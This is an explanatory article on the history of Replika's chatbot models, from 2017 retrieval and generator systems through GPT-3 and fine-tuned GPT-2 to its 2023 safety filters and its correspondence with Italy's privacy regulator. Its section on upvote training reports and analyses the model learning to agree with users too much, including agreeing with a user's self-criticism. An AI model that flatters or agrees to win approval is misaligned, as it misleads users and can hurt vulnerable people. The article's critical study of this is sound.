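# Replika's language models, from scripts and GPT-3 to in-house models

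## What Replika is and how its first chatbot worked

Replika is a companion app in which users chat, mostly by text, with a bot that acts as a friend. Luka, Inc., which Eugenia Kuyda co-founded, opened it to the public in 2017, and according to Replika's website it had more than 42 million users in 2026. Luka's earlier product was a chatbot that recommended restaurants. After Kuyda's closest friend, Roman Mazurenko, died in a road accident in Moscow, her team used his chats with friends to build a memorial bot that imitated his writing. Artem Rodichev, who led Luka's AI team, recalled in RE•WORK's *Would you call Siri your friend?* that people who had never met Mazurenko had long, emotional conversations with the bot. People talked the same way with bots that imitated the musician Prince and three characters from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*. Luka concluded that chat suited emotional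 conversation, and by the time of Kuyda's December 2016 interview, Software Engineering Daily's *Bot Memorial with Eugenia Kuyda*, the company was working on a personal AI friend for anyone.

The software that writes Replika's replies has changed several times since then, and three terms help explain the changes. A script is a reply, or a sequence of replies, that people write in advance and that a rule or a detected topic triggers. A retrieval model scores stored replies against the user's message and sends the best match. A generative model composes a new reply word by word, so it can answer messages that no writer foresaw, but it can also produce sentences that nobody at the company has read.

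Luka's retrieval and generative models were neural networks. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts gradually as the network processes examples. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower dataset, which for Replika is mostly dialogue. In 2017 Luka trained its dialogue models from scratch on tweets. It later adapted models that other organisations had pretrained.

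### One message's way through the system

The fullest account of the early system is Replika's *Building an Emotional conversation with Deep Learning*, an undated set of slides by the engineers, available on a slide-sharing site. The slides appear to date from late 2017. Time.Graphics' *Birth of Replika*, an online timeline, links the original file to a folder named "scai2017" in Luka's account on the code-hosting site GitHub. The name matches a workshop in Amsterdam on 1 October 2017, announced in ACL's *The First International Workshop on Search-Oriented Conversational AI (SCAI)* (2017). The contents also fit that date, since the engineers counted 1.4 million sign-ups and listed a small public dataset among Luka's releases but not the much larger code release of early 2018.

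The slides name the chatbot's components but not the order in which they ran, so the sequence here is one reasonable reading. Suppose a user writes, "I'm not talking to my sister Anna." A parser picks out names, here "Anna", and checks the text for hard-coded keywords. Several classifiers then label the message. One judges whether its sentiment is positive or negative, one assigns an emotion, one detects negation (here, "not"), and one recognises that the user has stated something about themselves.

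The next step was fuzzy matching, in which a model compared the message with given sentences and estimated whether they meant the same thing. If Luka had prepared a conversation for users who had quarrelled with a relative, a single reference sentence such as "I had a fight with my family" could match many wordings of the same news. If nothing matched, the retrieval model could look for a reply in its stored sets, which Luka had organised by topic, with separate sets for questions about the user's profile and for statements about the user. The generative model could write new replies, and the engineers listed its uses as small talk and two features called "Cake mode" and "TV mode". For photographs, vision models recognised faces, pets and objects and generated a question about the picture.

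The scenario connected all these components. It was a graph whose nodes were points in a conversation and whose constraints governed movement between them. The slides show a typical small-talk scenario with the parser, classifiers, fuzzy matching, retrieval model and generative model all attached, so Replika did not run on a single model in 2017. Even when a neural network composed a sentence, a person had laid out the point in the conversation where it appeared.

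### How the retrieval model chose a reply

The retrieval model turns the user's message and each stored reply into vectors, or lists of numbers, and measures how close they are. Each word receives 300 numbers, initially from word2vec, a method that gives similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. A two-layer LSTM (long short-term memory network) then processes the sentence one word at a time, updating a running memory at each step. The network is bidirectional, with one pass running forwards and another backwards, so the values at each word reflect the words on both sides of it. Max-pooling then combines these values into one vector per sentence, regardless of the sentence's length, by keeping the largest value that occurred at any word for each position in the list.

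To compare two such vectors the model takes their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. Training uses triplets made up of a context c (the user's message), the reply r+ that a person really gave to it, and a wrong reply r−. The aim is to bring down this quantity, the triplet ranking loss:

max(0, m − cos(c, r+) + cos(c, r−))

The loss is zero once the true reply outscores the wrong one by at least the margin m. Until then it is positive, and each training step adjusts the parameters to move c towards r+ and away from r−. Three of the engineers, Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev, set m at 0.05 in *Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System* (2017).

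In an example with invented scores, the message "I can't wait until I graduate" and its true reply, "What college do you go to?", have a cosine similarity of 0.62. A wrong reply drawn at random, "The bus leaves at nine", scores 0.10. With the margin of 0.05, the loss is max(0, 0.05 − 0.62 + 0.10) = max(0, −0.47) = 0, so the model learns nothing from this triplet. If the wrong reply is instead the user's own sentence repeated back, with a score of 0.60, the loss is 0.05 − 0.62 + 0.60 = 0.03, and training lowers the repetition's score.

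The second case matters because the basic model tended to echo the user's message. In an example from Fedorenko and colleagues, a user asks "What is the purpose of living?" and gets back "What is the purpose of existence?" A message and its true reply often share a subject, while a randomly drawn wrong reply is nearly always about something else. A network can therefore do well in training just by matching subjects, which favors replies that repeat the message.

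To address this, the engineers used hard negative mining. For each true reply, they searched the batch of 512 training pairs for the wrong reply with the closest score, rather than picking one at random. They also let the user's own message count as a wrong reply, and these repetitions eventually made up as much as half of the wrong replies in a batch.

In their slides, the engineers reported a total gain of 40% in mean average precision (MAP) and 20% in recall. In the published experiment, each test message has one correct reply, so average precision is 1 divided by that reply's position in the ranking (0.5 for second place, 0.1 for tenth). MAP is the mean over all messages. Recall@10 is the share of messages whose correct reply ranks in the top ten. Fedorenko and colleagues tested on 509 short exchanges, with every message and reply in the pool of candidates, roughly a thousand in all.

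| Method | Average precision | Recall@10 | Mean position of the echo (0 is top) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong replies | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Same model, exact echoes deleted afterwards | 0.16 | 0.48 | not applicable |
| Hard negatives from replies only | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Hard negatives from replies and messages | 0.17 | 0.53 | 19.43 |

The percentages on the slides are evidently relative, since going from 0.12 to 0.17 is a gain of about 40% and going from 0.45 to 0.53 is a gain of a little under 20%. The two set-ups differ somewhat (the published model was trained on 79 million tweet-reply pairs and used 256 numbers per word), but the gains agree closely. The improved model placed the person's actual reply in its top ten about half the time. A message can have many good replies, but the test counts only one as correct, so this score understates how often the model chose a good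 reply. For "Lunch was delicious", the improved model's first choice was "Who did you go out with?", which would work very well in a chat whether or not it was the person's actual reply.

As the second row shows, deleting exact copies of the user's message, with no retraining, raised average precision to 0.16. The correct reply can score at most 0.5 when an echo is ranked first, so removing the echo helps immediately. Retraining added less on that measure, but it put more correct replies in the top five (43% against 37%). It also demoted paraphrases, which a filter for exact copies misses. Even in the best model, the user's message still scored 0.09 higher on average than the true reply. One possible reason is that the engineers left out of training any wrong replies that already outscored the true one, because training on the hardest cases had led to poor results. This would have excluded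 the worst echoes.

The retrieval model also gained an encoder that took in recent dialogue history as well as the last message, which improved results by 10%, measured by users' reactions. Ranking always produces a top reply, even when every stored reply is bad, so a simple classifier estimated whether the top reply was relevant and filtered it out if it wasn't. The fuzzy matching model reused the retrieval model's context encoder with a small classifier on top. The encoder's tendency to favour sentences of similar meaning, which was a problem when choosing replies, was useful for matching.

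### The generator and its release as CakeChat

Luka's generative model was a sequence-to-sequence network, the standard design at the time. An encoder compresses the incoming text into a vector, and a decoder uses that vector to write the reply one word at a time, choosing each word based on the ones before it. The engineers used a hierarchical version, in which one network encodes each utterance and a second encodes the series of utterances, so the reply can depend on more than the last message. They credited this change with a 20% gain in quality as judged by users.

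The decoder also received two extra inputs. A persona embedding is a learned vector that represents a particular speaker and makes that speaker's vocabulary more likely. An emotion embedding does the same for a mood, so the same message can get a joyful, angry or sad reply. The engineers lowered the probability of swear words during sampling. They also tried beam search, which keeps several likely partial sentences at each step and gave steadier but less varied replies, and a reranking method that gave more variety but ran slowly. They left out attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder look back at individual words of the input, because it was slow and did not improve quality. Attention later became the core of the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3.

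Luka released a version of the generator as open-source code in early 2018. Rodichev described it as part of Replika's technology, and the documentation, Luka's *CakeChat* (2018), describes the design in much more detail than slides do. The downloadable model reads up to three utterances of at most 30 tokens each (a token is a word or punctuation mark) and writes replies of at most 32 tokens. Luka trained it on about 50 million Twitter dialogues, 11 gigabytes of text, after using its own classifier to label every utterance as neutral, joy, anger, sadness or fear. The sample replies in the documentation, "I'm fine!" and "Of course!", are short.

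CakeChat does not preserve the 2017 system exactly. A GitHub copy of an older description lists different software libraries, so Luka rewrote at least part of the code after release, and the current settings may not be the original ones. Luka's engineers later added a notice at the top of the documentation that the project is unmaintained. They recommended using transformer-based dialogue models instead, such as Microsoft's DialoGPT, which they said work better.

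### Data, scale and the share of generated replies

Rodichev told RE•WORK that data was the main obstacle. A bot that talks like a good friend needs a lot of chat between friends. Companies with their own messengers, such as Facebook and Google, had this data, but Luka did not, so it used tweets and their replies instead. Luka added anonymised logs of its users' conversations, with their likes and dislikes. It also paid for a little work through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, but the engineers found it expensive.

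According to Replika's slides, the team had only 12 GPUs, the processors used to train neural networks, and training a model from scratch took about a week. In service, a single response took no more than 100 milliseconds. The models handled around 30 million requests a day, with peaks of 100 a second for each model. That daily total averages about 350 requests a second, so at least four models must have shared the load. One user message could call on several models, so the request count is not a count of messages.

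The engineers also gave an overall conversation quality of 85% "by users' likes", meaning the share of rated replies that users marked with a thumbs up. Users rated few replies. The slides mention millions of messages and thousands of reactions, or roughly one rating per thousand messages, and people who bother to rate may differ from those who don't. The figure also combines scripted, retrieved and generated replies, so it isn't evidence that the neural networks talked well. The same caution applies to the gains of 10% and 20% by users' reactions, which appear without sample sizes or margins of error. The slides are much better evidence of the system's design, because they come from the people who built it, and the published paper and the CakeChat code confirm the main parts.

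The only estimates of how much of the conversation each part supplied are Kuyda's, made from memory. In the February 2023 interviews in The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda* (the transcript prints many of Kuyda's answers under the host's name), Kuyda recalled a retrieval model that chose among perhaps 100,000 canned replies, along with "a huge chunk" of scripted material. People loved the app even though the sequence-to-sequence generator worked so badly that, in Kuyda's words, it "could as well be some randomizer spitting out words".

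This verdict is harsher than the engineers' slides suggest, but it agrees with what practitioners thought at the time. *Deep Learning for Chatbots, Part 2*, a programming tutorial from WildML, warned that generative models made grammatical mistakes and gave irrelevant or inconsistent answers, and it advised anyone building a chatbot to use retrieval. Kuyda put the early product at 90% scripts and retrieval and 10% generative AI, and the product of early 2023 at 90% generative. Kuyda did not specify whether these were shares of messages, features or something else, and such round, symmetrical numbers are best read as "mostly" and "a little". In 2023, Luka still used scripts and retrieval for messages about self-harm.

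## What the engineers measured when they replaced GPT-3 with GPT-2

Generated replies became a serious part of Replika only with transformers, the networks built around attention. Kuyda recalled in *Eugenia Kuyda*, a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, that Luka had treated its earlier generative models as a last resort. GPT-2, a transformer from the research company OpenAI, was the first that could work alongside the retrieval models. Luka began using its successor, GPT-3, after it came out in mid-2020. By the end of 2021, Luka had gone back to GPT-2, using versions that it trained further and ran itself.

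Denis Fedorenko's slides, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), give the engineers' account of that decision. A link in Time.Graphics' *From GPT-3 to In-House Intelligence* leads to a folder named "conversations2021". MTS AI (2021), which had a speaker on the programme, announced a Moscow conference called Conversations 2021 for 3 December 2021. Replika then had more than ten million registered users and handled more than ten million messages a day.

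### How GPT-3 wrote replies

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers. Other companies used it through the OpenAI API, a paid service that returned GPT-3's continuation of the text they sent. Luka joined the beta test in 2020, and OpenAI opened the service to everyone in 2021.

GPT-3 works by continuing a text, so a chatbot has to present the conversation to it as an unfinished document, called a prompt. Fedorenko's example opens with a sentence introducing a dialogue between two people. The conversation so far follows, with each line labelled "Person A" or "Person B", and the text ends with a new "Person A:". The most likely continuation is what Person A would say next, which becomes Replika's reply. The software has to cut off the output after that reply, because GPT-3 would otherwise go on to write Person B's answer.

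GPT-3 did not store a conversation between messages. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data* (2023) describes the usual remedy, in which the server appended the dialogue history to a prompt template and sent the whole text to GPT-3 at every turn. OpenAI charged for both input and output text, so replies became more expensive as a conversation grew.

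Luka first tried GPT-3 unmodified and then fine-tuned it on the company's own data, working closely with OpenAI. Kuyda said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the results were worse without fine-tuning. At the time, Luka's main measure was whether users said, at the end of a conversation, that it had made them feel better, worse or the same. About 80% of conversations made people feel better. Kuyda credited GPT-3 with three or four percentage points of that but didn't describe the comparison behind her estimate.

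GPT-3 supplied only about one reply in five. Several models produced candidate replies, and a separate ranking model selected the highest-ranked one. Replika users in 2020 therefore read a mix of text generated by GPT-3 and other models, retrieved sentences and scripted replies, with no labels to tell them apart.

### Why Luka left

According to Fedorenko, the API's advantages were that GPT-3 wrote excellent replies and OpenAI ran the model. The disadvantages were the price, the lack of direct access to the model for experiments, and the obligation to comply with OpenAI's terms of use. Price mattered especially for a system that generates several candidate replies and shows one, since Luka would be paying for text that no user saw.

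Luka's other explanations are mostly about control. McStay (2022), in *Replika in the Metaverse*, reports that Replika found GPT-3 limiting because the company had too little control over the dialogue model and over introducing new features, and had trouble improving the product. This fits the complaint about access, since an engineer who has the model's parameters can retrain it on new data every week or change how it generates text, while an API customer could do only what OpenAI offered.

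A common explanation is that OpenAI's limits on sexual content forced the move, and an anonymous Time.Graphics entry states this as fact. The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*, from early 2023, reports that the company said it wanted to add new features faster and have better control. The article itself suggests that OpenAI's restrictions "could be" another reason.

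OpenAI's terms played some part in Luka's decision to replace GPT-3, but the idea that OpenAI's rules on sex forced the decision is only a guess, though a sensible one. Kuyda said in 2020 that many users chose a romantic relationship with their Replika, and a company in that position might prefer not to advertise sexual content as a motive. The third drawback on Fedorenko's slide also confirms that OpenAI's terms were a burden, although the slide doesn't include a particular rule. But price and access were good enough reasons to leave on their own, and nothing from Luka shows that it would have stayed if OpenAI had permitted sexual role-play.

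### Training the replacement

Luka wanted a model that matched GPT-3's quality, could handle Replika's traffic, and could be trained in reasonable time on limited hardware. It started from GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced in February 2019 and, according to a review article titled *ChatGPT*, released in phases because of worries about abuse. Anyone could then download and modify GPT-2, which was not true of GPT-3. Replika's "in-house" model was therefore an OpenAI model that Luka had adapted and ran on machines it controlled.

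The engineers took the pretrained GPT-2 from a software library maintained by the company Hugging Face and fine-tuned it on Twitter dialogues, using training settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. They started with the 117-million-parameter version, then moved up to the versions with 345 million and 774 million.

They judged each version in two ways. The offline measure was perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that a person really wrote. For a reply of N tokens it is

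exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ))

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, given the context and the tokens before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Perplexity is cheap to compute and needs no users, but like the 2017 ranking test it counts only one recorded reply as correct. So the engineers also put the models in front of users and compared their upvote shares.

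After the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Luka changed the training data. The company had saved replies that GPT-3 wrote for Replika, along with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The engineers trained GPT-2 on the replies with a thumbs up.

They then applied the same method to the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and ran short of memory. During training, a GPU has to store several numbers for each parameter: its value, the direction in which to change it, and running averages that steady the changes. A common set-up takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 24 gigabytes for a model of this size, plus the memory needed to process the text. Fedorenko put the minimum at a GPU with 32 gigabytes. Luka used sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU works on different examples and stores only part of these numbers, fetching the rest from the other GPUs when needed. To save money,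 the engineers rented spare cloud machines that the provider could take back at short notice, so they had to adapt the training to survive interruptions. They also found one popular combination of training libraries unstable and advised the audience against it.

### How a small model can beat its teacher on upvotes

The model learned from GPT-3's replies and ended up with a higher upvote share than GPT-3 because Luka trained it on only some of those replies.

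Suppose GPT-3 answers a certain message in a warm, specific style half the time and in a vague style the other half. In this invented example, raters upvote 95% of the warm replies and 60% of the vague ones, so GPT-3's upvote share is 77.5%. Out of 1,000 rated replies, 475 warm ones and 300 vague ones get a thumbs up. Warm replies make up 61% of this upvoted set, compared with 50% of all GPT-3's replies. A student model that copied the upvoted set perfectly would have an upvote share of about 81.5%.

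The gain follows a simple rule. If u is the chance that raters upvote a particular reply, and p is the average of u over everything the teacher writes in answer to the message, then a perfect copy of the upvoted replies has an upvote share of

p + Var(u) / p

where Var(u) is the variance of u, a measure of how widely the replies differ in appeal. The student gains nothing if all the replies are equally likeable, and it gains more the more uneven the teacher is. In the example the gain is four points, so the student could imitate GPT-3 rather clumsily, lose up to four points through its own mistakes, and still draw level.

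The task also suited a small model. GPT-3 could translate, write computer code and answer questions on thousands of subjects, while Luka's model needed only to write short, friendly replies in one format. A higher upvote share doesn't show that GPT-2 matched GPT-3 at other tasks. Nor does it show that the replies were good for people, since this kind of training favours replies that users upvote.

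Replika also used upvotes to choose which reply to show. McStay describes a ranking model, based on Google's BERT, that predicted which candidate reply a user was most likely to upvote. BERT suits this job because it reads complete sentences, but *How to build a State-of-the-Art Conversational AI with Transfer Learning* points out that it can't finish an incomplete one, which is why GPT-2 generated the replies. The share of displayed replies that users upvoted therefore depended on the ranking model's choices as well as the quality of GPT-2's writing.

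### What the upvote comparisons show

Fedorenko concluded that the finished model was better than the OpenAI API and that leaving the API had definitely been worth it for Luka. The evidence is a series of bar charts of upvote share. The early charts compare GPT-3 with the three smaller GPT-2 models. The later ones compare GPT-3, the 774-million-parameter model with and without training on upvoted replies, and finally the 1.5-billion-parameter model. According to a note beside the 774-million result, quality doesn't always grow linearly with size.

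The bars have no printed values, but the axes limit what they can be. The axis runs from 65% to 83% on the early charts and from 75% to 85% on the later ones. GPT-3 and the ordinary 774-million-parameter model appear on both sets, so if every bar fits its chart, their upvote shares were between 75% and 83%. The best GPT-2 model can't have led GPT-3 by more than ten points, and the lead was probably smaller. Starting the axis at 75% makes a gap of two or three points look large.

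Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. In 2017 users rated roughly one message in a thousand. If that rate still held, ten million messages a day would produce 10,000 ratings, and an 80% upvote share measured on 10,000 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. A test lasting a few weeks could detect a one-point difference, even with the ratings split among several models.

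Bias is harder to rule out. The slides give no dates or sample sizes and don't describe how Luka assigned users to models. If Luka ran an A/B test, randomly giving users different models over the same days, the comparison would be fair for people who rate replies. If it compared GPT-3's results from one period with GPT-2's from another, a new ranker or a different mix of users could have produced the gap. The engineers had good reason to run a proper test, since they were choosing a model for millions of people, but they were also presenting their own decision at an industry conference.

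Comparisons across years are even less reliable because the figures, though all near 80%, measure different things. The 85% likes from 2017 covered the whole chatbot, including its scripts. The 80% that Kuyda gave in 2020 came from a question about whole conversations. The 2021 charts show upvotes on individual replies from particular models. Time.Graphics reports that positive ratings rose from 71% in early 2021 to 85% later that year and attributes the rise to GPT-3, although according to the same entry, Luka began moving away from GPT-3 at the end of 2020. Both numbers are also axis labels on Fedorenko's charts, so the writer may have mistaken gridlines for results.

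It is also unclear which GPT-3 Luka's model had beaten. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and neither Kuyda in 2020 nor Fedorenko in the slides said which one Replika used. McStay, summarising Replika's statements, calls the 774-million-parameter model "half of GPT-3", but it is less than half of one per cent of the size of the largest GPT-3. Perhaps Luka used the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which is roughly twice as large as Luka's model. "GPT-3" could also be a mistake for the largest GPT-2, which is almost exactly twice as large.

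If Luka was renting the full GPT-3, the result is surprising, because a model less than a hundredth of its size overtook it on Replika's own measure. The result is much less surprising if Luka was renting the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which was smaller than its final GPT-2.

### Serving 2,000 replies a second

Luka was now responsible for running the model. Fedorenko gave the load as 200 requests a second, with ten candidate replies for each, or 2,000 replies a second. Ten million messages a day average about 116 a second, so 200 is plausible for busy hours. The user sees one reply per message, so the system discarded at least nine of every ten replies it generated.

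Several standard techniques made this practical. Half precision stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32, which shrinks the largest GPT-2 from about 6 gigabytes to 3 and speeds up the arithmetic. Kernel fusion merges several small operations into one, so the GPU spends less time moving intermediate results in and out of memory. With dynamic batching, the server waits briefly to collect requests and processes them together. At 200 requests a second, a 20-millisecond wait gathers four requests, or 40 candidate replies, which a GPU can process together much faster than one at a time. The engineers also ran several batches at the same time.

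Caching attention saves even more work. A transformer uses all the earlier tokens to generate each new one, and without a cache it reprocesses the whole text at every step. To write a 20-token reply to a 100-token context, it would process 100 tokens, then 101, and so on up to 119, for a total of 2,190. If it stores its results for the earlier tokens, it processes the context once and then only the newest token at each step, for a total of 119, or about one eighteenth as many.

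When traffic rose, Luka reduced the number of candidates. This kept replies quick, but the ranker had fewer to choose from, so Replika's conversation may have been slightly worse at busy times.

The most consequential cutback was a limit on the length of the model's input and output. Fedorenko considered 100 tokens enough. In English that is about 75 words, or seven or eight short messages, and the model received nothing from earlier in the conversation. The version of GPT-3 used in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data* accepted 4,000 tokens, and the instructions at the top of each prompt, at about 120 tokens, would alone have exceeded Luka's limit.

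Other parts of the system therefore had to keep track of a divorce that a user had mentioned twenty messages earlier. Kuyda said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020 that most of Replika's memory had to be scripted. The app stored facts such as a user's job or marital status in a profile, and scripts retrieved them, although Luka also fed some models a few phrases about the user. A better generator did not change this, because upvotes on single replies mostly depend on how well the reply answers the last few lines.

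### When the change took effect

The switch has no firm date. Time.Graphics dates its start to the end of 2020. That fits Humans in the Loop's *Artem Rodichev* (2021), a podcast episode from early 2021 in which Luka's head of AI discussed why GPT-3 is not always the best solution. By Fedorenko's talk in December 2021, the engineers were describing the switch as finished.

Sources differ on the size of the GPT-2 model that replaced GPT-3. Thompson, in *Replika*, lists the 1.5-billion-parameter version as the model in use in February 2022, and The Decoder gave the same figure as an upper limit a year later. McStay, writing in December 2022, gives 774 million. Luka trained the smaller model first, so McStay most likely drew on an older company statement. GPT-3 returned as an option in 2023, and Replika's help page now describes a combination of the company's own language models, other companies'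 models and scripts.

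## What the company told users and regulators about its larger models from 2023

At the start of 2023, Replika's generated replies still came from GPT-2 models, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters. In February, in the first of two interviews with The Cognitive Revolution, Kuyda said that Luka had long been unable to afford a much larger model. The company had raised $11 million, all of it at least six years earlier, and had relied on its own revenue since. It was now preparing to replace the model for every user.

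### The plan of February 2023

Kuyda said free users would move to a model with 6 billion parameters and then to one with 20 billion, while subscribers would get one with 175 billion. She also promised longer context and better memory. Luka was still testing candidate models at the time, so the ones it released may have differed from these plans.

Luka was already A/B testing one part of the plan with new users, a switch between its own model and GPT-3. Kuyda expected everyone to have the switch and Luka's own larger models within a week or two.

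Larger models need more memory and computation to run. In half precision, the largest GPT-2 needs 3 gigabytes of GPU memory, a 6-billion-parameter model needs 12, a 20-billion one needs 40, and a 175-billion one needs 350, which is more than four 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. Computation grows roughly in proportion to model size, so each word from the 175-billion model takes over a hundred times as much computation as a word from the largest GPT-2. Kuyda said the average was 100 messages a day for each active user.

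Luka was fine-tuning pretrained models on its own conversation data and intended to replace them later with models of similar sizes that it trained itself. Kuyda wanted to learn from fine-tuning first, to avoid mistakes in that training. She didn't name the pretrained models, but the research group EleutherAI had by then released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, for anyone to use, and they are the obvious guess. The 175-billion-parameter model for subscribers was probably going to be GPT-3, at least at first. The largest GPT-3 is that size, and when the host raised the connection, Kuyda described the GPT-3 switch and added that Luka would train its own larger model later in the year.

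The host had also asked a Replika whether it ran on OpenAI's technology, and it had answered yes. That answer is poor evidence, because a language model can write a plausible reply without any information about its own origin. According to Kuyda, other companies' models always handled a smaller part of the conversations. Suppliers could change their rules any day, and using a fine-tuned model through OpenAI's service cost about ten times as much as using a standard one.

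### Advanced AI mode

A week later, in the second interview, Kuyda listed "advanced AI functionality" among the features Luka was building. Luka presented the finished feature in an undated Replika blog post, *Introducing Advanced AI mode*. A switch in the chat turned on a larger model with "dozens of billions of parameters" that could process much longer contexts. The subscription included a pack of advanced messages, and users could buy more.

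Kuyda had spoken of moving subscribers to the larger model outright, but the announcement gave them only a limited number of messages on it. The announced size, "dozens of billions" of parameters, is also hard to match with the plan. Twenty billion is too small for that phrase, and a company with a 175-billion-parameter model would normally advertise it as more than a hundred billion. Luka may have chosen a model between those sizes, or the announcement's writer may have described GPT-3 loosely. The announcement doesn't name a supplier or mention free users' models.

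About a year after the first interviews, Kuyda returned to The Cognitive Revolution for *AI Friends, Real Relationships with Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's Founder & CEO* and confirmed that Luka had released a much larger model to existing users. So many of them objected that the company spread the change over weeks and months and kept a legacy model for people who refused it. She compared the old models with the smaller versions of GPT-3 but gave no size for the new ones. Her comparison is consistent with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The upgrades to 6 billion and 20 billion parameters are still known only as plans.

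### The safety system around the model

Luka described the software around its language model in another undated Replika blog post, *Creating a safe Replika experience*. The post refers to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and presents a larger model as a goal for the coming year, so the software it describes was built around the old, small model.

Luka had trained that model on more than 100 million dialogues, at first from the open web and later also from users' feedback. It used classifiers and paid annotators to find harmful material, which it deleted or edited. The company then fine-tuned the model on several hundred sample answers about subjects such as racism, sexism, abuse and data privacy. These were meant to teach the model to object to violence and discrimination while leaving room for discussion.

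Several hundred examples can change a model trained on 100 million dialogues because the model can already write a firm, polite objection, and fine-tuning only has to make that kind of answer more likely. Luka reported that the new model gave safe responses more often and that the method "worked reasonably well in short contexts", but it published no figures. Longer conversations are harder, partly because Luka designed the model to align with the person it was talking to, so a user's earlier messages could shift its answers towards that user's views.

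A classifier also sorted every message, from the user or the model, into one of five classes: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. Luka used the labels during training to remove harmful candidate replies. In live conversations, the system used the labels and the user's chosen relationship with their Replika to help select a suitable kind of answer.

Luka didn't trust the generative model to respond to users who wrote about wanting to hurt themselves. Instead, the retrieval model chose from replies that staff had selected, or a script took over. The script asked what had triggered the feelings and whether the person was in a safe place, and it gave hotline numbers. Users could also start scripts through a "Get Help" button with nine categories, including panic attacks and sleeplessness. Luka had prepared these scripts with cognitive behavioural therapists. Its staff wrote other scripts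 when a controversy was in the news, because writing a script was much faster than retraining a model.

All of this depends on the classifier recognising the message, and Luka published no error rates. Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that Luka's filters let through fewer replies than OpenAI's, but some of the additional replies they block may be harmless.

### What upvotes taught the model

Training on upvoted replies had helped a small GPT-2 overtake GPT-3 on Luka's own measure. By early 2023 the company had acknowledged two side effects. Kuyda blamed Replika's very short answers on "training on our own users' feedback a little bit too much", because users tended to like shorter, sweeter messages. She said the new models gave longer answers. In its safety post, the company said that users upvote replies that agree with them, so the model may learn to agree too much.

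A small preference is enough to cause this. Suppose a model agrees with the user in half its replies, and users upvote 90% of the replies that agree and 70% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 rated replies, users upvote 450 that agree and 350 that don't, so a model that copies the upvoted replies will agree 56% of the time. If the company keeps collecting ratings and retraining, the ratio of agreeing to other replies grows by a factor of 9/7 each round. After five rounds the model agrees 78% of the time, even though users in this invented example upvoted most of the replies that didn't agree.

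The ranking model could have a much larger effect in a single step. If each of ten candidate replies has an even chance of agreeing with the user, and the model always ranks agreement higher, users see a reply that disagrees only when all ten do, which happens about once in a thousand messages.

Luka illustrated the harm with a user who types "I'm not good enough". Replika would occasionally agree with this. Luka explained that people who write this often want comfort or are afraid it might be true, but the model responds to the literal meaning. Agreeing with most statements, such as that a film was good or a boss was unfair, is friendly and earns a thumbs up. A model that has learned to agree in general will sometimes also agree with a user's self-criticism, when a friend would object.

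The five-class filter may not catch the mistake. "I'm not good enough" doesn't mention self-harm, so it can pass as safe and go to the generative model. A reply such as "You're right" contains no insult, so it can also pass as safe if the classifier checks it without the message before it.

Luka hoped that larger models would recognise such patterns better. They might, but training on the same upvotes would still reward a larger model for agreeing with users. Luka also cited research by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that larger models can behave worse without proper guidance. Kuyda described a more direct remedy in the first February interview. Luka was building a way for users to say beforehand what they wanted from a conversation, such as to feel less lonely or to be challenged, and to report afterwards whether it had worked and which messages had helped. A user who asked to be challenged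 could then reward a reply that disagreed.

### What Luka told the Italian regulator

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, formally questioned Luka. On 2 February 2023 it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and Luka blocked the app in Italy. The Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), which includes an English translation, summarises the letters that followed.

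In March 2023, Luka listed "the design of proprietary artificial intelligence (AI) models" among the ways it protected privacy. A month earlier, Kuyda had described fine-tuned pretrained models, with GPT-3 as an option. The two accounts are compatible if "proprietary" means that Luka owned the adapted models and ran them itself, but not if it means that Luka had built its models from scratch or that every reply came from them. Luka added that it shared conversations only with essential service providers, which could include OpenAI. The decision doesn't name a language model or give a size.

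Luka was more specific about training in a letter of May 2023. To refine the model, it used three kinds of data:

- Reactions to individual replies, which users could mark as "like", "dislike", "love", "funny", "meaningless" or "offensive".
- Feedback on a conversation, for which users chose "happy", "neutral" or "sad".
- Snippets, or small parts of conversations that gave context to the reactions and feedback.

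The snippets are necessary because a thumbs up for "I'd love to!" is useless for training without the message that came before. Luka said it removed names, addresses, telephone numbers and other identifiers and shuffled the snippets at random, which makes it harder to reconstruct one person's conversation. Staff then labelled the data, used it to improve the model and its filters, and tested the result. These steps amount to periodic retraining, so a conversation would not change the model while it was happening, although the Garante describes the model as constantly improving through interaction with users.

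Luka also told the authority that it did not use personal data for model development. That is true only if the cleaned snippets no longer count as personal data. Under EU law, information remains personal if someone could reasonably link it to an individual. For example, the invented snippet "my sister is the only vet on our island and she's just left her husband" contains no name, address or number, but the sister's neighbours would recognise her.

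The Garante's findings give reason to treat Luka's letters with caution. Luka said that its mobile app had an age gate before February 2023, but the Garante found that Luka had asked users only for their name, email address and gender. In July 2023 Luka reported a language analysis tool that would detect users under 18, but when the Garante checked in 2025, the tool reacted only if users stated unambiguously that they were minors. The Garante's technical checks covered age verification and the reporting of bad replies but not the training process, so Luka's account of that process is unverified.

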